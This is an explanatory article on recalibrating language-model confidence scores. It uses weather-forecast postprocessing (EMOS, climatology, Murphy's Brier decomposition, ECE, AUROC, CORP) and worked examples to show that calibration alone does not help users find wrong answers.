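# Recalibrating AI confidence scores: what it does for calibration and for telling right answers from wrong ones

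## Confidence scores, ensemble forecasts and recalibration

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that accompanies a language model's answer and that a user reads as the chance that the answer is correct. Raw scores are often inaccurate. For example, answers with a score of 0.9 may be right only 70% of the time. A developer can correct this without retraining the model through recalibration, which means fitting a formula that converts each raw score into a more accurate one, so that answers with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. If recalibration works, can a user then tell which answers are wrong?

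Recalibrating confidence scores is not enough to show users which answers are wrong. Someone who reads 100 answers, each with an accurate 80% score, can expect about 20 mistakes but doesn't know where they are. To find them, the user needs scores that tend to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, which is a separate property from calibration. Weather forecasters have long worked with both properties, and they correct their raw forecasts with a method called EMOS (ensemble model output statistics). *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) covers northern tropical Africa, where the corrected forecasts for parts of the region were calibrated but no better than long-run averages.

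### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The most direct confidence score comes from these probabilities. It is easy to get for multiple-choice questions, where a single token gives the answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had models answer four-option questions with a digit and used the probability of the chosen digit as the confidence score.

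*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes a common way to score longer answers, which is to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Each extra token can only lower the product, so some researchers adjust for length, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several such variants. A more basic problem is that the score measures the probability of a particular wording rather than of the fact it states. A model might split its probability between "Einstein" and "Albert Einstein", which would give each wording a lower score even though the answer is the same. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that people who can use a model only through a company's interface may not see the token probabilities at all.

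A second source of confidence scores is P(True), introduced by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. The user shows the model its finished answer and asks whether it is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token "True". If that probability is unavailable, the user can ask the question several times and use the share of "True" replies as the score, as *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) does.

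The model can also state its confidence in words or as a number. Some prompts request a probability together with the answer. Kumaran and colleagues instead showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to pick one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* includes a prompt that requests the two best guesses and a probability for each. The stated confidence is generated text, and it need not match the token probabilities of the answer.

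The last source is agreement among repeated answers. The user asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and counts how many replies match. The intuition is that a confident model should give stable answers. The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found cases where all the repeated samples gave the same wrong answer.

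There are many ways to build a score from these ingredients. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* alone compares 27 scores, 13 of them based on agreement. Researchers have not settled which source is best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* argues that the ranking can change with how one measures it, even for the same answers. The scores all use a scale from 0 to 1, which encourages people to read them as frequencies even when no one has checked them against outcomes.

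### Ensembles and climatology

A weather forecast starts from an analysis, which is an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere based on observations. A computer model then calculates how that state will evolve. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, an error in the analysis too small for a forecaster to notice can become large some days later. Forecasters therefore usually run the model many times from very slightly different starting conditions, often with slightly altered physics as well, as described in the World Meteorological Organization's *Guidelines on Ensemble Prediction Systems and Forecasting* (2012). Each run is called a member, and together the runs form an ensemble. If 10 of 50 members produce a storm, the raw probability of a storm is 20%. The further the members drift apart, the less predictable the weather is likely to be.

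The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced its first ensemble forecasts in 1992, according to its *Fact sheet*. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* describes the present system, which runs 50 altered forecasts and one unaltered control forecast up to 15 days ahead.

Raw ensembles tend to be overconfident because they sample the uncertainty "assuming that the forecast model is perfect", as the Met Office's *What is an ensemble forecast?* puts it, and no model is perfect. If the model makes a certain valley too warm, it will do so in every member, and a thunderstorm too small for the model's grid will be missing from all of them. The members therefore differ from one another by less than they should. *Rapid adjustment and post-processing of temperature forecast trajectories* (2019) treats this narrow spread as usual for weather ensembles. It is especially a problem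 near the ground, where local detail matters most.

Meteorologists check an ensemble for overconfidence by ordering its members from lowest to highest and noting where the observed value falls. Over many forecasts from a sound ensemble, the observation lands in every position about equally often. If the ensemble is overconfident, the observation falls below the lowest member or above the highest too often. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, still saw that pattern in ECMWF's wind forecasts for late 2025, both from its physics-based model and from its newer AI model.

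Ensemble forecasting closely resembles repeated sampling from a language model. Both involve running one model many times and treating agreement among the runs as a sign of certainty. Comparing the runs with each other cannot reveal an error they all share.

Climatology is a much simpler kind of forecast that uses only past observations for the place and time of year, with no model of today's atmosphere. If rain fell in a town on 30 of the last 100 days in early June, climatology gives a 30% chance of rain for every day in early June, regardless of current conditions. Because such a forecast takes very little work to produce, it is a natural baseline for more elaborate forecasts to beat.

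### Two forecasters of rain

Two people forecast rain in that town every morning for 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. The first always announces 30%. The second ranks the days perfectly by their chance of rain, but her probabilities are too extreme. She announces 1% when the chance is 10%, and 99% when it is 50%.

| Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Second forecaster, recalibrated |
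|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 30% | 1% | 10% |
| 60 | 18 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 30% | 99% | 50% |

Calibration, which meteorologists also call reliability, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The first forecaster is calibrated because it rained on 30 of the 100 days when he gave a 30% chance of rain. *Calibrating ensemble reliability whilst preserving spatial structure* (2014) notes that climatology would also be perfectly reliable if a forecaster issued it every day. The second forecaster is badly calibrated because half the days when she gave a 99% chance of rain stayed dry.

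Discrimination is a forecast's ability to separate events from non-events, or a confidence score's ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The first forecaster has none, because he gives wet days and dry days the same number. The second gave her highest number to a third of the wet days and only a seventh of the dry ones. Somebody planning a picnic could ignore the exact percentages and still do well by choosing a day on which she gave a low one. But her separation is far from clean. Two of the wet days are in her lowest group, and even a perfect ordering by chance of rain would have left them there.

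Extreme numbers don't show that a forecaster discriminates well. Kocsis and Baran separate sharpness from discrimination by treating sharpness, the concentration of a forecast, as a property of the forecast alone, whereas calibration depends on forecasts and observations together. If the second forecaster drew lots each morning to choose between announcing 1% and 99%, she would be very sharp but would discriminate no better than the man who always announces 30%.

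Skill is the proportional improvement in an accuracy score over a reference forecast, very often climatology. A skill of one means a perfect forecast, zero means no improvement, and a negative value means the reference was better. The first forecaster has zero skill against climatology because his forecast is climatology. When accuracy is measured by the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, the second forecaster's raw numbers are about 16% worse than a constant 30%, mostly because of the ten dry days to which she gave 99%. The probabilities in the last column are about 8% better than the constant.

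The size of the improvement depends on the reference. Measured against her own raw forecasts, the corrected forecasts show an improvement of about 20% rather than 8%, although the forecasts are the same. Corrected forecasts can be much better than the raw ones and still have little or no advantage over climatology.

### What recalibration needs

Replacing 99% with 50% requires knowing what happened on earlier days when the second forecaster announced 99%. Recalibration always needs a record of past cases, with the raw forecast and the known outcome for each. Stockdale (2024), in the ECMWF training lecture *Post-Processing of Ensemble Forecasts*, explains that weather centres once used roughly the previous two months of forecasts. Now they also run the model on dates from many past years to get a longer record. The forecasts in the record should come from a system as similar as possible to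 the one in daily use, since a correction for one model's errors may not suit another's.

EMOS fits a regression to such a record. Its inputs are typically the ensemble's average and spread, and its output is a full probability distribution for the quantity being forecast, such as tomorrow's temperature. The fitted coefficients adjust the distribution's width and move its centre to remove bias. Kocsis and Baran, for example, fitted EMOS separately at each weather station, using data from the preceding 60 days.

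For a language model, the record consists of questions with known answers. Kumaran and colleagues set aside 1,000 questions for recalibration and used a different 1,000 for their main experiments. They used temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits by one fitted number. A number above one brings the probabilities closer together and lowers the probability of the leading answer. Another common method, Platt scaling, passes the raw score through an S-shaped logistic curve with a fitted slope and intercept. Stockdale includes logistic regression, which uses the same curve, among the ways to recalibrate an ensemble forecast, with one coefficient to correct bias and another to set the steepness.

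In the comparison with weather forecasting, a raw ensemble corresponds to a model's raw confidence, EMOS to temperature or Platt scaling, and climatology to the base rate, which is the share of the model's answers that are correct. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right could give every answer a confidence of 0.7. Its scores would be calibrated on those questions but useless for finding the 30 mistakes. The base rate changes with the questions, just as climatology changes with place and season. A model may be right nine times in ten on easy trivia and far less often on obscure dates.

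Zhu and Ebert, of the American and Australian research centres NCEP and CAWCR, write that statistical correction can in principle always make weather forecasts reliable, but that matching forecasts to observed frequencies cannot improve resolution, their term for discrimination. *Calibrating ensemble reliability whilst preserving spatial structure* attributes this to the correction having no information about the case at hand beyond what the raw forecast contained. The WMO warns that calibration commonly reduces resolution, while Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, expect a loss only sometimes.

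If the rule carries over to language models, the value of a recalibrated score depends mostly on how much the raw scores already differed between right and wrong answers.

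## How one accuracy score splits into calibration and discrimination

A single accuracy score contains one part for calibration and another for discrimination. Separating them can show how much the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers contributes to the score. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to do this in 1973, and the arithmetic is the same for rain forecasts and for a language model's answers.

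Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. It gives only two different confidence scores, and both are too high.

| Confidence score | Answers | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 608 | 76% |
| 0.60 | 200 | 92 | 46% |

### Three measures of the same answers

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower is better. A correct answer with a score of 0.95 adds a penalty of only 0.05² = 0.0025, while an incorrect one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The average over the 1,000 answers is 0.2284. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.70, the base rate, would produce 0.21, so the model's own scores are about 9% worse than a constant. (Brier's original version counts both possible outcomes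 and comes out twice as large, which matters when comparing published figures.)

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If an answer has a true chance q of being correct and the model states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, and the second doesn't depend on p. Stating anything other than the true chance therefore increases the expected penalty. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

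Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures only calibration. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes the usual way to compute it for language models. The analyst divides the 0-to-1 confidence scale into equal-width bins, often 10 or 15, and sorts the answers into them. For each bin, the analyst calculates the absolute gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. Here the gaps are 0.19 and 0.14, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.19 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.18.

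AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. The curve plots the share of correct answers that score above each possible threshold against the share of incorrect answers that do. The area under it equals the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. The example has 700 × 300 = 210,000 such pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 65,664 of them and the lower score in 17,664, and the other 126,672 are ties. The AUROC is therefore 0.614, not far above the 0.5 expected from a score with no discrimination.

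AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) points out that the ROC curve stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. Replacing the model's scores of 0.95 and 0.60 with 0.02 and 0.01 would leave its AUROC at 0.614.

### Murphy's split

Murphy's result comes from applying the equation for the expected penalty to groups of answers with the same score. If a group has score p and the share of its answers that are correct is o, its average penalty is (p − o)² + o(1 − o). This is 0.0361 + 0.1824 for the 800 answers at 0.95, and 0.0196 + 0.2484 for the 200 at 0.60.

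Averaging the first terms over all 1,000 answers gives the reliability term, 0.8 × 0.0361 + 0.2 × 0.0196 = 0.0328. Despite its name, this term measures miscalibration, so it is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecast.

The second terms average 0.1956. They measure how much the outcomes still vary among answers with the same score. By a standard rule of statistics, the variation within groups equals the total variation minus the variation between groups. The total is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which Murphy's split calls uncertainty. The variation between groups is the resolution, which is the average squared distance between each group's share correct and the base rate. Here it is 0.8 × (0.76 − 0.70)² + 0.2 × (0.46 − 0.70)² = 0.0144. Putting the pieces together gives

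Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

0.2284 = 0.0328 − 0.0144 + 0.2100

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. It is largest when half the answers are correct and almost disappears when nearly all are. A model that is right 99% of the time could give every answer a confidence of 0.99 and get a Brier score of about 0.01 with no discrimination. A low Brier score may therefore reflect easy questions, so *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) limits comparisons of the uncertainty term to a single model and dataset.

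The formula for resolution includes the share of correct answers in each group but not the score the model gave that group. The scores affect resolution only by determining which answers are grouped together. This is the exact form of the weather forecasting rule that matching forecasts to observed frequencies cannot improve resolution.

### The limit on skill after recalibration

In the example, recalibration replaces 0.95 with 0.76 and 0.60 with 0.46. This drops the reliability term to zero and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

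| | Raw scores | Recalibrated scores | 0.70 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.2284 | 0.1956 | 0.2100 |
| Reliability | 0.0328 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0 |
| Skill against the base rate | −9% | 7% | 0% |
| ECE | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.614 | 0.614 | 0.5 |

A perfectly calibrated forecast has a Brier score equal to uncertainty minus resolution. Resolution is an average of squares and cannot be negative, so the forecast never scores worse than always predicting the base rate on the same data. The two scores tie when every group has the same share of correct answers.

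The qualification "on the same data" is needed because the values 0.76 and 0.46 and the base rate of 0.70 all come from these 1,000 answers. The frequencies will be a little different in the next 1,000, and a forecast with very little resolution could then score worse than the constant forecast.

For a calibrated forecast, skill against the base rate is resolution divided by uncertainty, which in the example is 0.0144 ÷ 0.21, or about 7%. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) gives a general version that also covers uncalibrated forecasts by subtracting miscalibration from resolution before dividing. For the raw scores, this gives (0.0144 − 0.0328) ÷ 0.21, or about −9%. In ordinary regression, the general version becomes R², the share of variance explained.

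Recalibration improved the Brier score by 0.0328 in all. More than half of that, 0.0184, only brought the model level with a constant 0.70.

No choice of two new numbers can push the skill above 7%. A higher figure would require giving different scores to answers that now share one, and the score alone doesn't show which of the 800 answers at 0.95 are more likely to be wrong. Later sections call the resulting error "grouping loss". A user who rechecks only the low-scoring answers will find 108 of the 300 mistakes, whether that score is 0.60 or 0.46, and will miss the 192 that have the high score.

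### Sharpness

Sharpness, the concentration of probabilities near 0 and 1, does not by itself make confidence scores better. The raw scores in the example are sharper than the recalibrated ones but have a worse Brier score.

Among calibrated forecasts, sharper ones are better because they have higher resolution. When every stated probability equals the observed frequency in its group, resolution equals the variance of the stated probabilities, so it increases as they spread further from the base rate.

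Dimitriadis and colleagues proved in 2023 that if two forecasts of the same events are both calibrated and one is sharper, the sharper one also does better on discrimination, judged by the whole receiver operating characteristic curve, and on average penalty under proper scores generally. The converse also holds. One forecast counts as sharper only if the average of every convex function of it is at least as large as for the other forecast, and strictly larger for some, so in many pairs neither forecast is sharper.

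They illustrate the theorem with an event whose probability depends on four independent pieces of information. One forecaster knows all four, another knows three, and so on down to one, and each gives the correct probability given what they know. All four forecasters are calibrated, but those with more information make sharper forecasts and discriminate better. In this setting, the extra sharpness comes from the extra information, which a recalibration formula cannot supply.

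Older work may use "sharpness" in another sense. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) follows a usage that goes back to the forecaster Frederick Sanders, in which "sharpness" means the variation left within groups. This variation is 0.1956 in the example, and lower is better.

### Why ECE alone misleads

Stating 0.70 for every answer gives an ECE of zero, because all 1,000 answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70. *JUCAL* (2026) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warn about this. The constant ties with the recalibrated scores on ECE, although only the recalibrated scores help a user find mistakes.

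A forecaster who always states the base rate can get a lower ECE than one who knows and reports the exact chance that each answer is correct. The exact chances take many different values, so the answers are split into small groups. In a limited sample, the share correct in each small group differs from the true chance by luck, and ECE counts those differences as errors. Always stating the base rate puts every answer in one large group, where most of the luck cancels out. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that the earlier measures of calibration error have the same weakness, because a forecaster who ignores all information about the individual cases gets an equal or lower error than one who tells the truth.

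ECE can also jump when the scores barely change. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives an example in which half of a model's answers are correct and every answer has a score of 0.50, so the ECE is zero. If the score of each correct answer rises to 0.51 and that of each incorrect one falls to 0.49, the scores separate right from wrong perfectly, and the Brier score improves slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24. But the ECE, calculated without bins, rises to 0.49, because all the answers at 0.51 are correct and none of those at 0.49 are.

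This matters when choosing between real confidence scores. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family on factual questions and mathematics problems. One confidence score came from asking the model to choose among five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". Another came from agreement among ten sampled answers. The researchers had predicted that agreement would have the lowest ECE, but it did not. The results below cover the 842 test questions that had every type of score.

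| | Stated confidence | Agreement among answers |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, 15 bins | 0.037 | 0.070 |
| Resolution | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| Brier score | 0.171 | 0.147 |

A developer who looked only at ECE would pick stated confidence, which has half the resolution of agreement and a worse Brier score. With only 28% of the answers correct, uncertainty is about 0.202, and skill is roughly 15% for stated confidence and 28% for agreement. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low ECE to calibrated stated confidence staying near the base rate. It never went above 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set. These models are small by current standards, so the gap may not be the same size in larger ones, but the arithmetic that allows it still applies to them.

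### Splitting the score without bins

The example has only two scores, so the way to group the answers is obvious. Real confidence scores can take hundreds of values, many of which occur only once, so an analyst must group them into bins before calculating observed frequencies. The choice of bins can change the result. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted observed frequency against forecast probability for EMOS rain forecasts in Niamey, the capital of Niger. Using 9, 10 or 11 equal bins produced drastically different plots of the same forecasts.

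Binning also introduces error into Murphy's equation, which is exact only when all the scores in a bin are identical. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* used 10 bins and found that the three terms combined differed from the Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006 for confidence that models stated in words. That error is large when the quantity being measured may be as small as the 0.0144 in the example.

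Chatterjee and Barber (2026) report in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that no amount of data guarantees an accurate estimate of ECE without some assumption about the forecasts. They propose a substitute that compares cases with neighbouring scores.

The 2020 paper by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan makes a mild assumption, that a higher score never means a lower chance of the event, and lets the data choose the groups. Their method is called CORP, for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible" and the initial of the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The algorithm carries out isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting non-decreasing step function. It works like this:

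1. Put the answers in order of confidence, and start with each distinct score as its own group.
2. Wherever a group has a higher share correct than the next group up, merge the two and use their combined share.
3. Repeat until the shares never fall as confidence rises.

Five answers, sorted from least to most confident, might be wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third are out of order, so the algorithm merges them, and the fitted probabilities become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. This doesn't require anyone to choose bins, but five answers are far too few for the fitted probabilities to be reliable.

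CORP then needs only three Brier scores: one for the original forecast, one for the version recalibrated by isotonic regression, and one for the constant base rate. Miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated one. Discrimination is the constant's score minus the recalibrated one. Uncertainty is the constant's score itself. It follows that

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

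The equation is exact by construction, and Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. They also prove that the terms match Murphy's whenever the forecast takes discrete values and the observed frequencies never fall as those values rise. The 1,000 answers meet both conditions, so miscalibration is still 0.2284 − 0.1956 = 0.0328 and discrimination is still 0.21 − 0.1956 = 0.0144. The same method works with any other proper score in place of the Brier score.

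Dimitriadis and colleagues (2023) applied the method to day-ahead forecasts of solar flares on 577 days in 2016 and 2017. Flares of the relevant size occurred on 30% of the days, so uncertainty was 0.211, almost the same as in the example. The last column below is uncertainty minus discrimination.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score if recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
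| NOAA, United States | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.138 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.158 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.176 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 |

The Dublin forecast has the worst Brier score, but its main problem is calibration. Recalibration would put it almost level with the Belgian forecast and clearly ahead of the Korean one, which is already well calibrated and has little to gain. The last column is a best case, since the isotonic regression was fitted and scored on the same days. Still, the discrimination column is a better guide than the Brier score for choosing which forecast to recalibrate.

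### When AUROC and resolution disagree

AUROC and resolution both measure discrimination, and they usually agree. In a 2023 paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues compared entries in a forecasting contest and found that AUROC was strongly associated with CORP's discrimination term but only weakly with the Brier score itself.

Resolution, unlike AUROC, ignores whether the higher scores go to right or wrong answers. If a model gave every wrong answer 0.9 and every right answer 0.1, its resolution would be the highest possible, because the scores separate the two groups completely, but its AUROC would be zero. CORP's discrimination term would also be zero, because isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing function, which cannot reverse the order of the scores and so merges all the answers into one group.

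AUROC and resolution can rank two confidence scores differently even when both are calibrated and assign higher values to answers that are more likely to be right. For calibrated scores with a given base rate, AUROC rises linearly with the average gap between the values given to two randomly chosen answers, while resolution is half the average squared gap. Squaring gives extra weight to large gaps, so resolution favours a score that singles out a few very doubtful answers.

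Suppose a second confidence score for the same 1,000 answers gives 0.75 to 900 of them, of which 675 are correct, and 0.25 to the other 100, of which 25 are correct. This score is calibrated. Its AUROC is slightly lower than the first score's (0.607 rather than 0.614), but its resolution is higher (0.0225 rather than 0.0144), and so is its skill (11% rather than 7%). Neither score is sharper in the strict sense, because the second has the lower minimum and the first, after recalibration, has a slightly higher maximum. If one had been sharper, AUROC and resolution would have had to agree, by the theorem on sharpness.

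Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, prefer the discrimination term to AUROC when the two conflict. They extend an objection by the statistician David Hand, who showed that AUROC is equivalent to averaging the loss from errors with weights that depend on the scores being evaluated. Comparing two models by AUROC therefore means weighting their errors differently, whereas the Brier score uses the same weights for both.

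The objection is sound if the aim is a single figure for overall accuracy. For finding mistakes, the better score depends on how many answers the user can recheck. If the user can recheck 100, the second score is better, because its low group contains 75 mistakes, while 100 answers from the first score's low group would contain about 54. If the user can recheck 200, the first score is slightly better, because its low group contains 108 mistakes, while the second score's 100 low answers plus 100 of the rest would contain about 100.

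## Rainfall forecasts that became calibrated without beating climatology

A recalibrated forecast cannot score worse than the base rate on the cases used to fit the correction. Weather forecasters use a harder test, in which they fit the correction on past days, apply it to new ones, and compare the result with a climatology that varies by place and date. In northern tropical Africa, forecasts corrected with ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) only roughly matched that climatology.

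### From an ensemble to a bell curve

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, introduced EMOS for quantities such as temperature and air pressure, which a bell curve describes reasonably well. Their ensemble covered the Pacific Northwest of North America and had only five members, each started from a different analysis of the atmosphere. EMOS replaces the members with a single normal distribution:

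mean = a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ

variance = c + dS²

Here X₁ to Xₘ are the members' forecasts and S² is the variance among them. The constant a removes a constant bias, and the b coefficients weight the members. The coefficients c and d convert the members' spread into a realistic margin of error. If the members are interchangeable, a single b applied to their average is enough.

Suppose the fitted values are a = −1, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 1.5, and the members average 24°C. EMOS centres its forecast on 23°C. If the variance among the members is 2, the forecast variance is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4, so the standard deviation is 2°C and the chance of exceeding 27°C is about 2%. If the members agree more closely, with a variance of 0.5, the standard deviation falls to about 1.3°C and the chance to about 0.1%.

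Ordinary regression would attach the same margin of error to both days. Letting the margin vary helps only if the ensemble's spread helps predict the size of its error. For individual pressure forecasts, Gneiting and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between the ensemble's variance and its squared error. If there had been no relationship, the fitted d would have been close to zero and every forecast would have had nearly the same width.

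EMOS can narrow a forecast as well as widen it. At Hope Airport in British Columbia, the five ensemble members' pressure forecasts for one day in May 2000 ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars. In a sound ensemble of five, the observation should fall within the members' range two-thirds of the time. The EMOS interval with the same two-thirds chance of containing the observation was much narrower, at 1007.3 to 1011.9 millibars. EMOS narrowed about 28% of the pressure forecasts in this way.

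### A distribution for rain

A bell curve suits rainfall badly because it gives some probability to negative amounts and none to exactly zero. In *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, Scheuerer (2013) instead used the generalized extreme value distribution, a skewed curve that can have a long tail of large amounts. Three numbers set its location, scale and shape. All the probability below zero is moved to exactly zero and becomes the probability of no rain. Probability concentrated at a single value like this is called a point mass.

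The ensemble determines the location and scale:

location = α₀ + α₁ × ensemble mean + α₂ × share of dry members

scale = β₀ + β₁ × mean difference between members

The mean difference is the average gap between ensemble members over all possible pairs. Scheuerer chose it over the standard deviation because a single extreme member affects it less. The shape doesn't depend on the ensemble, so the fitting procedure estimates one value for all the forecasts.

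Scheuerer's procedure starts from α₀ = 0, α₁ = 1, α₂ = −1, β₀ = 0.1, β₁ = 1 and a shape of zero. For an ensemble that averages 4 mm of rain, with a fifth of its members dry and a mean difference between members of 3 mm, these values give a location of 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 mm and a scale of 0.1 + 3 = 3.1 mm. The resulting distribution gives a 15% chance of no rain and a 7% chance of more than 10 mm.

### Choosing the coefficients

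To fit the coefficients, a forecaster needs a score for whole distributions. The Brier score judges only one yes-or-no event at a time, such as whether more than 10 mm will fall. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt

F(t) is the forecast probability that the amount will be t or less, and y is the amount observed. The term 1{t ≥ y} equals 1 if the threshold t is at or above y, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same units as the forecast, here millimetres.

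Suppose a forecast gives a 50% chance of no rain and a 50% chance of exactly 10 mm, and 4 mm falls. At every threshold between 0 and 10 mm, F(t) is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 whether or not the observation lies below the threshold. The CRPS is therefore 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 mm. A forecast of 10 mm with certainty would have scored 6 mm, because the CRPS of a single-valued forecast is its absolute error.

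Maximum likelihood, the usual alternative to minimum CRPS, penalises large misses much more heavily, which tends to make the fitted distributions too wide. In the Pacific Northwest, intervals meant to contain the observed temperature two-thirds of the time contained it 72.7% of the time with maximum likelihood and 68.6% with minimum CRPS.

Forecasters commonly refit the coefficients every day on a rolling window of recent days. A short window follows the seasons closely but leaves fewer cases to learn from. Scheuerer used 30 days of forecasts for Germany and found that some coefficients, especially the one for the share of dry members, fluctuated unrealistically from day to day. He then started each day's optimization from the previous day's coefficients and stopped it after one step. This fitted the training days less closely but gave better forecasts for new days.

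### Nine ensembles and 132 rain gauges

*Skill of Global Raw and Postprocessed Ensemble Predictions of Rainfall over Northern Tropical Africa* (Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues, 2018) applied this version of EMOS to a region where thunderstorms bring most of the rain. The researchers evaluated nine global ensemble systems, from ECMWF and from weather centres in Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States, against observations from 132 rain gauges during the monsoon seasons (1 May to 15 October) of 2007 to 2014. They divided the gauges among the West Sahel, the East Sahel and the wetter Guinea Coast.

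Their climatology for a given gauge and date used up to 150 observations, taken from that date and the two days on either side in each of the previous 30 years. For EMOS, they pooled all the gauges in a region and fitted the coefficients on the latest 20 days. They also tried Bayesian model averaging, which gives each ensemble member its own rainfall distribution and averages the distributions using weights based on past performance.

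The raw ECMWF ensemble was overconfident and much too wet. At the Guinea Coast, about 56% of the observations were below the driest member's forecast. EMOS and Bayesian model averaging mostly corrected this, although the EMOS distributions still gave too little probability to extreme amounts. The table gives the Brier scores for forecasts of whether a gauge would record more than 0.2 mm in a day.

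| One-day forecast | West Sahel | East Sahel | Guinea Coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ECMWF ensemble | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Climatology | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| EMOS | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Forecasting a 50% chance of rain every day would score 0.25, which is better than the raw ensemble in all three regions. EMOS improved the ensemble's scores by 0.13 to 0.25, but that only brought them level with climatology.

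Bayesian model averaging did slightly better. It beat climatology in seven of the eight seasons in the West Sahel and in all eight at the Guinea Coast. If the two forecasts were equally good, the chance of it scoring better in all eight seasons would be 1 in 256, so the gain at the Guinea Coast is probably real. The gain is only about 4%, and that figure is rough because the published scores are given to only two decimal places.

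The results for rainfall amount were similar. For one-day totals, EMOS had a CRPS of 3.75 mm in the West Sahel, 2.15 mm in the East Sahel and 5.25 mm at the Guinea Coast, against 3.75, 2.08 and 5.28 mm for climatology. For five-day totals, where the exact timing of a storm matters less, Bayesian model averaging was 1% to 2% better than climatology.

Vogel and colleagues found more consistent gains when they replaced the gauges with satellite estimates of rain. Against the satellite data, Bayesian model averaging of the ECMWF ensemble beat climatology in every region and season. Its Brier scores were 0.17 against climatology's 0.19 in the West Sahel, 0.13 against 0.14 in the East Sahel, and 0.21 against 0.23 at the Guinea Coast. For rainfall averaged over boxes of roughly 550 by 220 km, CRPS improved by 6% to 11%. Averaging over this large an area reduces the penalty for a forecast that puts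 a storm in slightly the wrong place.

All nine raw ensembles did worse than climatology. After Bayesian model averaging, the ECMWF, South Korean, American and British systems did slightly better than climatology in most seasons in the West Sahel. A combination of seven systems outperformed each of them alone, but it also beat climatology only slightly.

### Why discrimination rose at the Guinea Coast

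In the Sahel, correction barely changed AUROC, which was slightly higher than climatology's. At the Guinea Coast, correction raised AUROC considerably. Rescaling the raw chance of rain without changing the order of the forecasts could not have produced that rise.

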